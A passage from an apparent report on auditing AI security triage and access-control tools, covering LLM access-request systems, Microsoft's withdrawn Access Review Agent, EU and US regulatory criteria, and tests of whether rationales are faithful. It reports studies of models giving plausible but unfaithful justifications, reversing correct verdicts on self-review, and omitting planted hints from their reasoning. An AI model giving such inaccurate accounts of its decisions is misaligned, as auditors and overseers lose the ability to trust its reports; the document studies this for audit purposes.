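Software can also learn the policy itself through policy mining, which, as Nobi and colleagues explain, extracts roles or rules from the access people already have. If a log shows that payroll staff tried to open salary records 400 times and the system allowed 396 of the attempts, a mining algorithm may propose the rule "payroll staff may open salary records". An administrator can read the rule and reject it before it takes effect.

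A classifier trained on logs, past decisions or the current state of access decides new requests without a written rule. For the accountant, it might use her department, her job title and the requested resource to estimate a likelihood of 0.93 that the company would allow the access, and grant any request above 0.5. If the classifier is a decision tree, the auditor can follow the branches that led to the grant, but a neural network has no such branches to follow.

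Both methods learn from the access the company has allowed, including access it allowed by mistake. A mining algorithm given the payroll team's current access could easily propose a rule that all payroll staff may export bank details. This error is harder to detect than a bad peer recommendation because once an administrator accepts the rule, the excess access becomes policy, and an auditor who compares permissions with policy will find nothing wrong. The auditor needs to know which rules came from mining and who confirmed that the jobs require the access they grant.

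Meta (2025) calls role mining a traditional process and describes an agent that configures access rules for a team as its successor. Classifiers that decide requests on their own still seem to be a research topic. Nobi and colleagues found several in their review of work from 2006 to early 2022, but the open problems they list include the difficulty of understanding a model's decision and the lack of real company data. Without such data, tests of these classifiers are weak evidence of how often they would wrongly grant access in a particular company.

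### Language models that read the request

A language model can read the reason the accountant typed into the request form, which a peer count doesn't include. It can also read a policy written in ordinary sentences. The weakness is that the person who wants access writes part of the text the model bases its decision on.

Meta's account is the most detailed from a company describing its own system. The system handles requests from employees to view a small part of a restricted table in Meta's data warehouse. One agent collects the employee's recent activity, such as tasks, code changes and incident reports, and infers why she wants the data. For example, if an engineer was called at midnight about a failed data pipeline, the data she opens next probably relates to the repair. A second agent examines her query and retrieves the data owner's written procedure and descriptions of the data. A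 language model then produces a decision and its reasoning, and a fixed risk calculation checks the result.

Each employee also has a daily budget based on how much data she typically accesses. This limits the harm from a wrong decision, although someone who habitually reads too much gets a larger budget. Meta's agents draft and negotiate ordinary permission requests with a person in the loop. Meta expects the agents to work more independently over time.

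Meta tests the system every day on historical requests but reports no error rates. If the test uses past decisions as the correct answers, repeating a past mistake will count as correct. Data owners can review individual decisions and send feedback, which may catch some of these mistakes.

Smaller companies can assemble a simpler version. In *Access Request*, a template from the vendor Budibase, a language model recommends approval or refusal and writes a rationale, and an administrator decides. The template shows that the parts are for sale, but it isn't evidence that anyone relies on them.

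The published tests come from research prototypes. *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash works through a request in six steps, from interpreting its context and validating the user to weighing the overall risk. The system returns an approval, a refusal or a conditional answer, with the policies it applied. The model alone got 10 of 14 test decisions right. The researchers then added deny rules, which are fixed and refuse certain requests regardless of the model's output. The score rose to 13 of 14, and the system no longer approved any test request that policy required it to refuse. Fourteen cases are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the improvement came from the fixed rules, which an auditor can read.

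In *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026), the model only translates a help-desk request about network access into a structured form. Rule-based algorithms then work out the change to the policy, and a person decides whether to put it into effect. Many popular models did poorly at the translation, but a few recent ones exceeded 95% accuracy. An auditor can compare the request with the structured version, which is much easier than judging an opaque decision. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) examines the harder case in which the model itself decides.

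Zisad (2026), in *LLMAC*, reports the most impressive accuracy: 98.5%, compared with 58.5% for attribute-based access control and 14.5% for role-based access control. LLMAC, a version of the small language model Mistral 7B, decides single actions rather than requests for a role. It was trained on invented requests to a homework system with seven policies, one of which lets only the author replace a piece of homework, and only before submission. The correct answers came from evaluating those policies.

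A far simpler program would probably have done as well. The role-based system's score of 14.5% is a warning sign, because tossing a coin gets about half of all yes-or-no decisions right. All the published scores fit a test of 200 requests in which only 29 should have been approved, 26 of them homework uploads and 3 replacements. On such a test, the role-based system would score 14.5% by approving everything, while a single rule that allows every upload and refuses everything else would get 197 right, or 98.5%.

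LLMAC's explanations may also be unreliable. In the published samples, the input consists of a user, an action and a file name. In one grading request, the file name indicates that the homework has been reviewed twice, but the model denies the request, explaining that grading requires at least two reviews. The policy is real, but the explanation conflicts with the file name, which is the only information about reviews in the input.

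### Microsoft's Access Review Agent

Microsoft's Access Review Agent dealt only with access reviews and never decided or advised on new requests. *The Microsoft Entra agent for smarter access governance* (Bawa, 2025) announced its public preview on 30 September. Bawa, a product director at Microsoft, described reviewers who face long lists with little context and approve everything. The agent would do the research and guide them through the decisions in a Teams chat.

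According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent looked for reviews that an administrator had marked for it, once every 24 hours, and considered seven signals:

- whether the person had signed in
- how close she was to the group's other members in the reporting structure
- whether her account was enabled
- whether her employment had ended
- whether the company's software had run a job-change workflow for her in the past 30 days
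- what reviewers had decided in earlier rounds of a recurring review
- for packages of permissions, who had requested and approved the access

The system calculated a deterministic score from these signals and used it to recommend approval or denial, so the same signals should always have produced the same recommendation. The documentation names the signals but not their weights, so an auditor cannot recalculate the score by hand. A language model then received the signals, wrote a short justification, and answered the reviewer's questions in the chat, but it played no part in choosing the recommendation. A fluent justification was therefore not evidence of careful reasoning behind the score, and an auditor would have needed a separate test to check whether the justification accurately reflected the score. The reviewer made the final decision, which Microsoft's system recorded under her identity.

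The second signal also appears in Microsoft's ordinary access reviews, where it is called user-to-group affiliation. The software calculates a person's average distance on the organisation chart from the other members of a group. Suppose three payroll colleagues share a manager, so each is two steps from the others, up to the manager and down again. An engineer who maintains the payroll system belongs to the same group but is six steps from each of them. Her average distance is 6, while theirs is (2 + 2 + 6) / 3, or about 3.3. If the difference meets the software's test for statistical significance, the software recommends removing her, although the payroll system may depend on her.

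The calculation also needs a correct organisation chart. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Entra ID Access Reviews Get Machine Learning Recommendations* notes that many companies neglect the links between employees and managers in their directories, and that guest accounts usually aren't in the chart.

None of the seven signals describes what a job requires. The job-change signal comes closest, but it covers only 30 days. In a quarterly review, it would miss the accountant's move if she had changed teams two months earlier. Using earlier decisions as a signal could also repeat old mistakes. If a manager once let her keep her old role without checking, that decision would count as a signal in the next review.

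In Practical 365's *Agents Should Use All Available Data*, Tony Redmond objected that the agent used no more information than a manual review. He wanted it to consider how sensitive a group's data was and whether members worked with the group's files. He also criticised the price of an average review of 20 decisions, which used 4.5 of Microsoft's computing units, or about $18 at the $4 per unit he quoted.

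The preview was also limited to 35 decisions per review, which excluded the long lists that reviewers are most tempted to approve without checking. It did not cover Azure resource roles or Entra's own administrative roles, where a wrong decision to keep access can do the most damage.

Microsoft removed the preview on 27 March 2026 and did not release the agent as a finished product. In a notice in its documentation, Microsoft said it had reassessed the agent based on customer feedback, but did not say what customers had objected to. It said it would apply the feedback and what it had learned about AI to the core access review product.

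*Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) records that Microsoft deleted the agent's main page and the page on its logs and metrics on 1 April. An auditor examining a January 2026 review may therefore need an archived copy to learn which signals the agent used. The company may also lack the agent's activity history and metrics, which disappeared if an administrator removed the agent. The recommendations and justifications for reviews it had already processed remained available in Teams.

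Microsoft's ordinary access reviews make recommendations even without the agent. Under one rule, they recommend removing anyone who has not signed in for 30 days. In a group review, a sign-in anywhere in the company's Microsoft environment counts, so an accountant who logs in every morning looks active even if she never uses the permission under review.

These recommendations can also take effect without a reviewer's decision. ManageEngine's *How to manage permissions using access reviews in Microsoft Entra ID* describes a setting called "Take recommendations", which adopts the software's recommendation when reviewers don't respond. If the administrator has also turned on automatic application of results, a user can lose access on the software's recommendation alone when a manager ignores the review email.

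## Choosing the laws and standards to audit against

An auditor needs written criteria for what should happen before she can say that a system was wrong to close an alert or grant access. Some criteria are laws, some bind a company only because a contract names them, and some are voluntary guidance.

The same law or standard can apply differently to different companies. Suppose the invented company sells payroll software as a cloud service in the EU, has a bank among its customers, and belongs to a group whose shares trade in New York. The EU's AI Act, its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its cybersecurity directive NIS2 all concern the company directly. DORA, the EU regulation on digital resilience in finance, binds the bank, which passes some of the requirements on to the company by contract. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers the group's accounts. Customers will probably ask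 for a SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on a supplier's controls, although no law requires one.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers security tools

Little in the text of the AI Act supports vendors' frequent claim that it requires explainable triage. Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are safety parts of regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, and systems intended for a use listed in Annex III. Two entries in that annex, critical infrastructure and employment, could plausibly cover security tools.

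The first entry covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The invented company may well count as critical digital infrastructure, because Recital 55 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, defines the term using a list in an earlier directive that includes cloud providers. However, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not qualify as safety components under the same recital.

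A recital only guides the interpretation of a law, but the European Commission has taken the same position. In *Critical Infrastructure*, the Commission's page of examples, an AI system that monitors a power grid's network traffic and alerts security staff is not high-risk. The example assumes that the system runs separately from the equipment that controls the grid. An AI system that looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data to support decisions on load or shutdowns is high-risk, but the page confusingly also exempts anomaly detection in grid data when a human operator checks the results. An auditor can ask what the tool can do once it finds something. If it can disconnect a machine that controls a turbine, the vendor will have trouble arguing that the tool's purpose is solely cybersecurity.

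Physical access gets stricter treatment than logins. The Commission counts AI cameras and radar that protect the perimeter of an energy site as high-risk. But Annex III, available in Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024), exempts biometric verification used solely to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A face check for logging in to a laptop is therefore not high-risk as a biometric system. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* adds that a system outside Annex III's critical infrastructure entry can still be high-risk as part of a regulated product.

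The cybersecurity exemption doesn't apply to the employment entry, which covers AI systems intended to decide on promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on a worker's behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A tool that recommends the payroll role because 90% of the accountant's colleagues hold it does none of these things, but one that scores employees by how suspicious their behaviour looks is much closer to being covered, particularly if the personnel department sees the scores. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile individuals, as a tool that scores their behaviour does.

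Whether a product counts as high-risk can depend on what the vendor writes about it. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft guidance under which multi-purpose AI systems, including agent platforms, fall under the high-risk duties unless their technical documents, marketing and contracts consistently exclude high-risk uses. An auditor should therefore read the sales brochure as well as the manual. A security product could well be high-risk if its behaviour scores are also advertised to line managers for use in appraisals.

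The Act would not require an explanation for every alert a triage tool closes, even if the tool were high-risk. It requires high-risk systems to have automatic logs, human oversight, declared accuracy figures, and output that the company using them can interpret. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but it expressly excludes systems under the critical-infrastructure entry. A worker who lost her access because of a high-risk behaviour score might be able to invoke Article 86, but a SOC could not use it to find out why its tool closed an alert.

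None of these high-risk duties applies yet, so an audit in 2026 can't correctly report a breach of them. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Most systems on the market before the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly.

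### When refusing access is an automated decision under the GDPR

The GDPR already applies, and it protects workers whose access a company refuses or removes. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

Having a manager click to confirm a recommendation may not be enough to take a decision outside Article 22. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU considered scores from the German credit agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. An access recommendation resembles such a score. If managers almost always follow recommendations against access, a court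 might treat the recommendation as the decision. This is an inference, since the SCHUFA case involved a score that one company supplied to another, not software that an employer runs on its own staff.

Most refusals probably have no significant effect. If the accountant can't export bank details until Thursday, she loses some time. The case is different for a contractor on hourly pay if the software disables all her accounts and she can't reach the only appeal form without logging in. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud through automated decisions that significantly affected them, with human involvement that was little more than symbolic. Drivers who lose their Uber accounts lose the work itself, so the ruling offers little guidance on refusing a single permission.

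Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis at work because few employees feel free to refuse. A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person reach a human, give their view and contest the decision.

Article 32 is the relevant provision for silent errors because it requires security appropriate to the risk and a process for regularly testing whether that security works. Article 22 doesn't address these errors. An employee with too much access has nothing to contest, and a wrongly closed alert isn't a decision about any particular person, even if the attacker later steals thousands of people's data.

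### What the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires of an explanation

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The information the agency sent her, however, indicated very good credit standing. The agency also told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

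In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people subject to such decisions have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

The words "actually applied" matter most to an auditor because they in effect require a faithful explanation, one that names what produced the decision. Dun & Bradstreet's account was easy to read but didn't fit the result. An access tool could have the same fault if it scores a request by one method and a language model then writes a plausible justification.

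The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell the accountant that the software would have approved her request if her job title had been "payroll accountant". The company can check this by changing the title in a copy of the request and running the software again, without knowing how the model works. A single statement like this may leave out other factors that mattered.

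An expert in the Austrian proceedings had called for much more, including the formula, the customer's value for each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after the customer's own. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's proposal, but an auditor would want something close to it because she has to check the explanation as well as understand it.

A company can't withhold an explanation simply by calling the model a trade secret. It must hand the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The company therefore needs a contract that requires its vendor to supply that information.

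### NIS2 and DORA

NIS2 covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud services, and takes effect through national laws. Article 21 requires measures for incident handling and access control, and procedures to assess whether the measures are effective. A 2024 implementing regulation adds detail for cloud providers and some other digital businesses, which must assess suspicious events against criteria set in advance and review access rights at planned intervals.

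The requirement for advance criteria is much harder to apply to a classifier that relearns its criteria from the alerts closed last month than to a fixed triage rule. The company can reduce the problem by writing down limits for the classifier, such as types of alert that it may never close.

Organisations under NIS2 must also send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. If software closes the only alert about an intrusion, nobody becomes aware of it and these deadlines may never begin. An auditor therefore can't treat an empty incident register as evidence that triage works.

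DORA has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. These firms must limit access to what people's approved functions require, set alert thresholds, test their detection mechanisms regularly and record incidents. Detailed rules under DORA require access reviews at least once a year, and at least every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. If the invented company's payroll service supports such a function, the bank's contract must also include rights to inspect and audit the company.

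Financial firms have to identify the root causes of incidents, and the final incident report under NIS2 must include the likely root cause. A company could probably meet either requirement by reporting that its tool closed an alert because the score was below the threshold, even if it cannot explain why the score was low.

### SOC 2 and Sarbanes-Oxley

The "SOC" in SOC 2 stands for System and Organization Controls, not security operations centre. An independent accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report using criteria from the American accountants' institute, the AICPA. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. Suppliers provide this contractual assurance because their customers insist on it.

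The SOC 2 access criteria require a company to authorise users before granting them access, remove access that is no longer authorised, and consider least privilege, the principle that people should hold only the permissions they need. The incident criteria require it to monitor for anomalies, judge whether they are security events, and respond.

The company writes its own controls to meet these criteria. One control might require the triage tool to close every alert scoring below 0.05 and log the closure. An auditor can confirm that the tool did so all year. She must also judge whether the control is suitable, but the criteria don't specify an acceptable miss rate to judge it by.

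The Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies to companies listed in the United States. Section 404 requires management to assess internal control over financial reporting, and at larger companies the external auditor also gives an opinion. Although access requests aren't mentioned in the Act, auditors test who has access to financial systems and who approved it, because the wrong combination of permissions lets someone falsify the accounts.

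Auditors can often test an automated control lightly. Standard AS 2201 of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of listed companies, allows them to rely partly on an earlier test if the program hasn't changed and the controls over program changes work. The reasoning is that unchanged software treats the same input the same way every time. A model that retrains weekly breaks this assumption, so the company has to freeze the model version or repeat the test after retraining.

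### NIST and ISO

SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. Federal agencies must use it, their cloud suppliers must follow parts of it under their contracts, and other companies can choose to adopt it. Control AC-2 requires that designated staff or roles approve new accounts and that existing accounts be reviewed periodically. AC-6 requires least privilege, AU-3 lists what a log entry must contain, and SI-4 and IR-4 cover monitoring and incident handling. None of these controls requires a model to give reasons. A company that lets software approve new accounts should check whether its version of AC-2 names a human approver.

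NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI but hasn't finished. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline from January 2026. The project changed its name in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". It focuses on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so the finished controls will probably deal more with tampering than with ordinary mistakes in triage.

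*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a NIST draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), is closer to the subject. It lists sifting alerts among the uses of AI in defence and warns that AI tends to be more opaque and harder to predict than other software. Betancourt (2026), in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*, notes that the draft contains recommendations and no requirements. One recommendation is that teams should be able to assess AI decisions and respond to errors.

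The profile is still a preliminary draft. According to NIST's renamed project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, the agency was still reviewing comments in autumn 2026. Guidance on logs is also unfinished. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how logging practices should change for AI. An auditor can borrow ideas from these drafts but can't fault a company for not complying with them.

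ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. It is voluntary, though a customer can require a certificate by contract. The certificate covers the management system and doesn't show that any particular tool is accurate. Organisations choose which of the standard's listed controls apply to them and justify the omissions. An auditor who receives a certificate should check that its scope includes the triage or access tool.

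### What each text demands

The table leaves out NIST's drafts because they contain no requirements. "No" means that the text has no such requirement for individual triage or access decisions.

| Text | Status | Record | Approval | Human oversight | Explanation | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems only | Law, from December 2027 | Automatic logs | No | Yes | Interpretable output, and reasons for some decisions | Declared accuracy |
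| GDPR | Law | Proof of compliance | No | A human on request, for most Article 22 decisions | Yes, for Article 22 decisions | Regular security tests, no set figure |
| NIS2 | Law | Incident reports | Management approves the security measures | No | Likely root cause of significant incidents | Checks of effectiveness, no set figure |
| DORA | Law for financial firms, contract for suppliers | Incidents | Access only for approved functions | No | Root cause of incidents | Tests of detection, no set figure |
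| SOC 2 | Contract | Evidence for each control | Yes, for access | If the company's controls include it | No | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Law for US-listed companies | Evidence for each control | Yes, in practice | If the company's controls include it | No | No |
| SP 800-53 | Law for US agencies, contract or voluntary for others | Yes | Yes, for accounts | Designated approvers for accounts | No | No |
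| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary or contract | Yes | Management approves the AI policy | The company decides | No | The company chooses its measures |

A company can meet most of these demands without anyone knowing why the model decided as it did. It can log verdicts, have a manager approve requests, let analysts overrule the software, and measure the error rate by comparing verdicts with what later proved true. Only the duties to explain require some knowledge of the model's reasons, and they apply to few of the decisions that triage and access tools make.

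### Approved but wrong

Most of the evidence these texts call for shows that someone approved a decision or that the software followed its settings, but not that the decision was correct.

On the payroll team, for example, 18 people can export employees' bank details, but only 3 need to. The other 15 may each have a valid ticket from two years ago, with a request, a manager's approval and a date. An auditor who samples 10 of the 18 finds 10 approved tickets and concludes that the approval control worked. If she instead checks whether each person's job requires the access, at least 7 of the 10 fail.

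Closed alerts present the same problem. The invented company's log may contain a score, a threshold and a time for all 9,000 alerts that the software closes in a day, and the entries for the 5 attack-related alerts look as tidy as the rest. If the auditor draws 25 closures at random, a common sample size for testing a control, she has about a 1.4% chance of including any of the five.

None of the texts in the table sets a maximum miss rate, so the company has to choose its own. Someone with the authority to accept the risk should approve the figure in writing, preferably with stricter limits for systems such as payroll. The auditor can then use the company's policy as her criterion. If the company has no figure, she can report that as a weakness under NIS2, because it cannot properly assess whether its triage is effective until it has decided how many missed attacks it will tolerate.

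## Reconstructing a decision and testing its explanation

In August, the invented company's auditor samples closed alerts from March and finds another impossible-travel alert about the accountant, again with logins from Lagos and Oslo. The rationale reads "closed as harmless, login from a known device". The auditor wants to know whether the triage tool would close the alert again on the same evidence, and whether the known device had anything to do with the verdict. She can find out in five steps:

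1. Collect the record of the decision and list what is missing.
2. Check the recorded facts against their sources, such as the login logs and the device inventory.
3. Run the tool again on the recorded inputs, several times.
4. Change the fact that the rationale names and run the tool again.
5. Ask an analyst who hasn't seen the verdict to judge the alert.

The fifth step is necessary because a wrong closure can pass the other four. If an attacker has stolen the accountant's laptop, the device is still known, the tool did rely on that fact, and a rerun gives the same verdict.

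### The record of one decision

Guidance for human analysts already covers part of what the auditor needs. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) used 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners to work out what a report on an alert should contain. Their list includes the investigation methods, the evidence and the root cause, in enough detail for an outsider to review them. When software makes the decision, the auditor also needs a record of its versions and settings.

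| Item | In the accountant's case | What the auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | The alert and both login records, as the tool received them | Whether the tool started from the right facts |
| Data retrieved | The inventory entry for the laptop, her logins over the past 30 days | What evidence the tool had |
| Failed or empty searches | A search for VPN use that timed out | Whether the tool found nothing or never looked |
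| Model and prompt version | The dated model name, the written instructions, the randomness setting | Which system to run again |
| Threshold | Close if the score is below 0.05 | Whether the same score would close the alert today |
| Rationale | "Login from a known device" | Which reason to test |
| Action | Alert closed at 10:04 | Whether the software decided or only recommended |
| Human override | None | Whether a person changed the verdict |

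The same list applies to access requests, where the retrieved data include the number of colleagues who hold a permission. For example, 90% of the payroll team might have access to bank details in March, when the tool recommends granting a request for the same access. If the company then removes unneeded access, an auditor who recalculates the team's peer share in August gets 15%, and the recommendation looks inexplicable.

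If several models share the work, the record has to include what each passed to the next. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a workflow in which one call to a language model plans the searches, a second summarises the findings, and a third gives the verdict from the summary alone. If the summary omits the Lagos login, the error will appear to be in the verdict step although it happened a step earlier. Eilertsen and colleagues stored the prompts and responses, so a reader can find the step that went wrong.

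Failed and empty searches matter in an audit but are easy to leave out of a log. Tsegai and colleagues tested an agent that chooses each search after seeing the result of the last. It dismissed 98.6% of attack-related alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Among harmless alerts, empty searches changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points in any of the five designs they tested. Their transcripts keep the server's error message when a query fails and record an empty result separately, so a reader can tell the two apart.

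### Running the decision again

In re-performance, the auditor repeats the decision from the same inputs and compares the results. A fixed rule should give the same result every time, so a mismatch means the record is wrong or someone has changed the rule. A classifier like AACT updates its investigation rates within minutes, so the auditor also needs the rates as they were at the moment of the alert.

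The tool may have changed since March. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a university SOC that researchers kept developing during a 14-month study while analysts used it on live tickets. Rerunning an early ticket on the final version would test a different tool from the one analysts used on that ticket.

Two models with equal scores can still make different decisions on individual alerts. Tsegai and colleagues ran one triage design on the same 300 alerts with two different models. Both models produced the same number of errors of each type, yet they disagreed on two alerts. If the accountant's alert were one of those two, a vendor's assurance that the new model performs as well as the old one would not help the auditor.

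Expired logs can make a rerun falsely match the original decision. If the company keeps login logs for 90 days, the March records are gone by August, and searching for them may well return zero rows and no error message. Agents tend to close alerts after empty searches, so the rerun may close the accountant's alert again. The auditor would then count this as confirmation. She should first check that each search returns as many records as it did in March.

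Language models can also give different answers to the same input. Most of the evidence comes from neighbouring security tasks:

- *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) covers recent Claude models that checked code for vulnerabilities, with 26 prompts run ten times each. On average, 81% of runs gave a prompt's most common verdict, and only about 8 of the 26 prompts got the same verdict all ten times.
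- In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results across three identical rounds, although Gemini came close.
- *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) is more reassuring about the analysis of security incidents. Scores varied little between runs for most types of task, but the models used different commands to solve similar questions.

Setting a model's randomness to zero may not make its responses consistent. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* cites research in which responses varied significantly even when the model always chose the most likely next word.

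A single rerun is therefore weak evidence. Suppose the tool closes the accountant's alert in 80% of runs. The original run and one rerun will agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the auditor has a 32% chance of seeing a mismatch even though nothing has changed. She should run the case many times and report the share of closures. This needn't be expensive. Eilertsen and colleagues ran their investigation 100 times per model, and each of the small commercial models they used cost less than $10. If all 100 reruns close the alert, the auditor can be 95% confident that the tool would escalate it in fewer than 3% of runs. If only 80 do, she should report that whether an analyst sees the alert partly depends on chance.

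Re-performance by people is even less stable. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), three analysts from the same SOC triaged the same unranked queue and escalated 62.2%, 17.2% and 24.2% of it. Their kappa was −0.021, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. However, four analysts in the study made 13,798 decisions in what appear to have been eight sessions of about 45 minutes, or less than two seconds per alert. An auditor who wants a human verdict for comparison should give at least two analysts enough time to read the evidence.

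### What each level of access allows

An auditor's access determines how many of the five steps she can carry out. In a replay environment, the tool runs against a preserved copy of the logs, so its searches return what they would have returned at the time.

| Access | What the auditor can check | What she still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether verdicts fit the company's policy and what later came to light | Whether the evidence supports the rationale |
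| Full logs | Whether the stated facts were true, which searches failed, which version and threshold applied | Whether a different fact would have changed the verdict |
| Replay environment | Whether the verdict is repeatable, and which facts change it | Which calculation inside the model links the fact to the verdict |
| The model itself, with the logs | How strongly each input affects the score, and whether the version is the one on record | Whether the calculation corresponds to a reason a person would recognise |

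Auditors can check a lot from full logs without rerunning the investigations. Tsegai and colleagues analysed the transcripts of 6,235 investigations, and the decisions they recovered matched the recorded totals exactly. Two separately written programs also gave the same result for whether each investigation had retrieved any records.

Their benchmark also shows that a replay environment is feasible. It feeds four days of recorded activity into a working SIEM with the original timestamps and machine names, and an agent can then search that activity as if it were live. A company could preserve the logs around a sample of alerts and replay them in the same way. It would have to copy the logs before they expire and include records as far back as the tool's longest search reaches.

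For most audits, a replay environment is probably more useful than access to the model. Many companies rent their language model from a vendor and can't give it to an auditor. Even with the model, an auditor can't reconstruct a decision made in March without the logs from March. Replaying that decision also requires the vendor to keep the March version of the model available.

### Plausible explanations that are wrong

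The three common kinds of explanation can all sound reasonable without being faithful, that is, without naming what produced the decision.

**Feature attribution** gives each input a share of the credit for the score. A very simple tool might close a login alert if the device is known or the address belongs to the company's VPN. In the accountant's case, both are true. A method that removes one input at a time gives neither any credit, because the other input keeps the alert closed. Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added, give each input half the credit. Both calculations are correct, but a screen limited to the top factor could show either input or neither.

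**Reasoning text** is what a language model writes before or alongside its verdict. The model can leave out something that influenced the verdict, or the text may come from a separate step, as the justifications in Microsoft's Access Review Agent did.

**Counterfactual explanations** state what would have changed the result, such as "the tool would have escalated this login if it had come from an unknown device". An auditor can test such a claim, but a language model can write one that nobody has tested.

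Users' reactions aren't enough to establish whether an explanation is faithful. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) found that explanations made analysts more efficient when they used Microsoft's phishing agent, but an unfaithful explanation might do the same. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found contradictory results even on whether explanations help. In some studies counterfactual explanations increased trust, while others suggested that they only added mental work.

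### Changing one fact

To test the accountant's rationale, the auditor copies the case and changes only one fact, making the laptop unknown. She has to make the change wherever the tool could find the information. If she only deletes the laptop from the inventory, 30 days of earlier logins from the same machine will still show that it is familiar. She then runs the original and the altered copy 20 times each.

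Suppose three different tools gave the same rationale. The table shows how many of 20 runs closed the alert.

| Version of the case | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Unknown device | 2 | 20 | 19 |
| Address outside the VPN | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Both changes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tool A passes because its verdict depended on the device. Tool B closed the alert because of the VPN address, so its rationale is unfaithful. Tool C would have closed the alert for either reason, so it fails the test that changes only the device, even though the device was enough for it to close the alert. Only the last row distinguishes Tool C from Tool B, which ignores the device, so an auditor who stopped after the second row would wrongly treat them alike.

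The difference also has to be larger than the tool's normal variation. A drop from 16 closures to 13 could easily be chance. A useful control is to change something irrelevant, such as the laptop's inventory number. If that also changes the verdict, the tool is reacting to any edit, and the result for the device is weak evidence that the device itself mattered.

When the auditor reruns an LLM agent with one fact changed, she has to decide whether to let it search again. An unknown device may prompt the agent to run additional searches, and something suspicious in the results may then cause the escalation. She can test the final judgment alone by giving the agent the original evidence with only that fact changed, or test the whole process by letting it search. She should state in her report which test she ran.

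Passing the test shows that the stated fact affected this verdict in this version of the tool. It doesn't show that the fact was the only reason or a good one. Tool A, for example, would also close an alert about a thief using the accountant's laptop. Showing that the tool's rationales are faithful in general would require testing a sample of cases.

Asking the model to check its own work can't replace the test. When Tsegai and colleagues had an agent review its own triage decisions, it corrected 16 errors but changed 79 correct decisions to wrong ones. In 74 of these 95 reversals, the agent had retrieved no new record. If a model can't reliably review its verdict, auditors have little reason to trust its confirmation that the rationale is accurate.

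### How often models leave out what influenced them

To find reasons that a rationale omits, researchers plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it, because changing the stated reason can't reveal them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with inserted hints, some of which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. When a hint changed the answer, the study checked whether the reasoning text acknowledged the hint.

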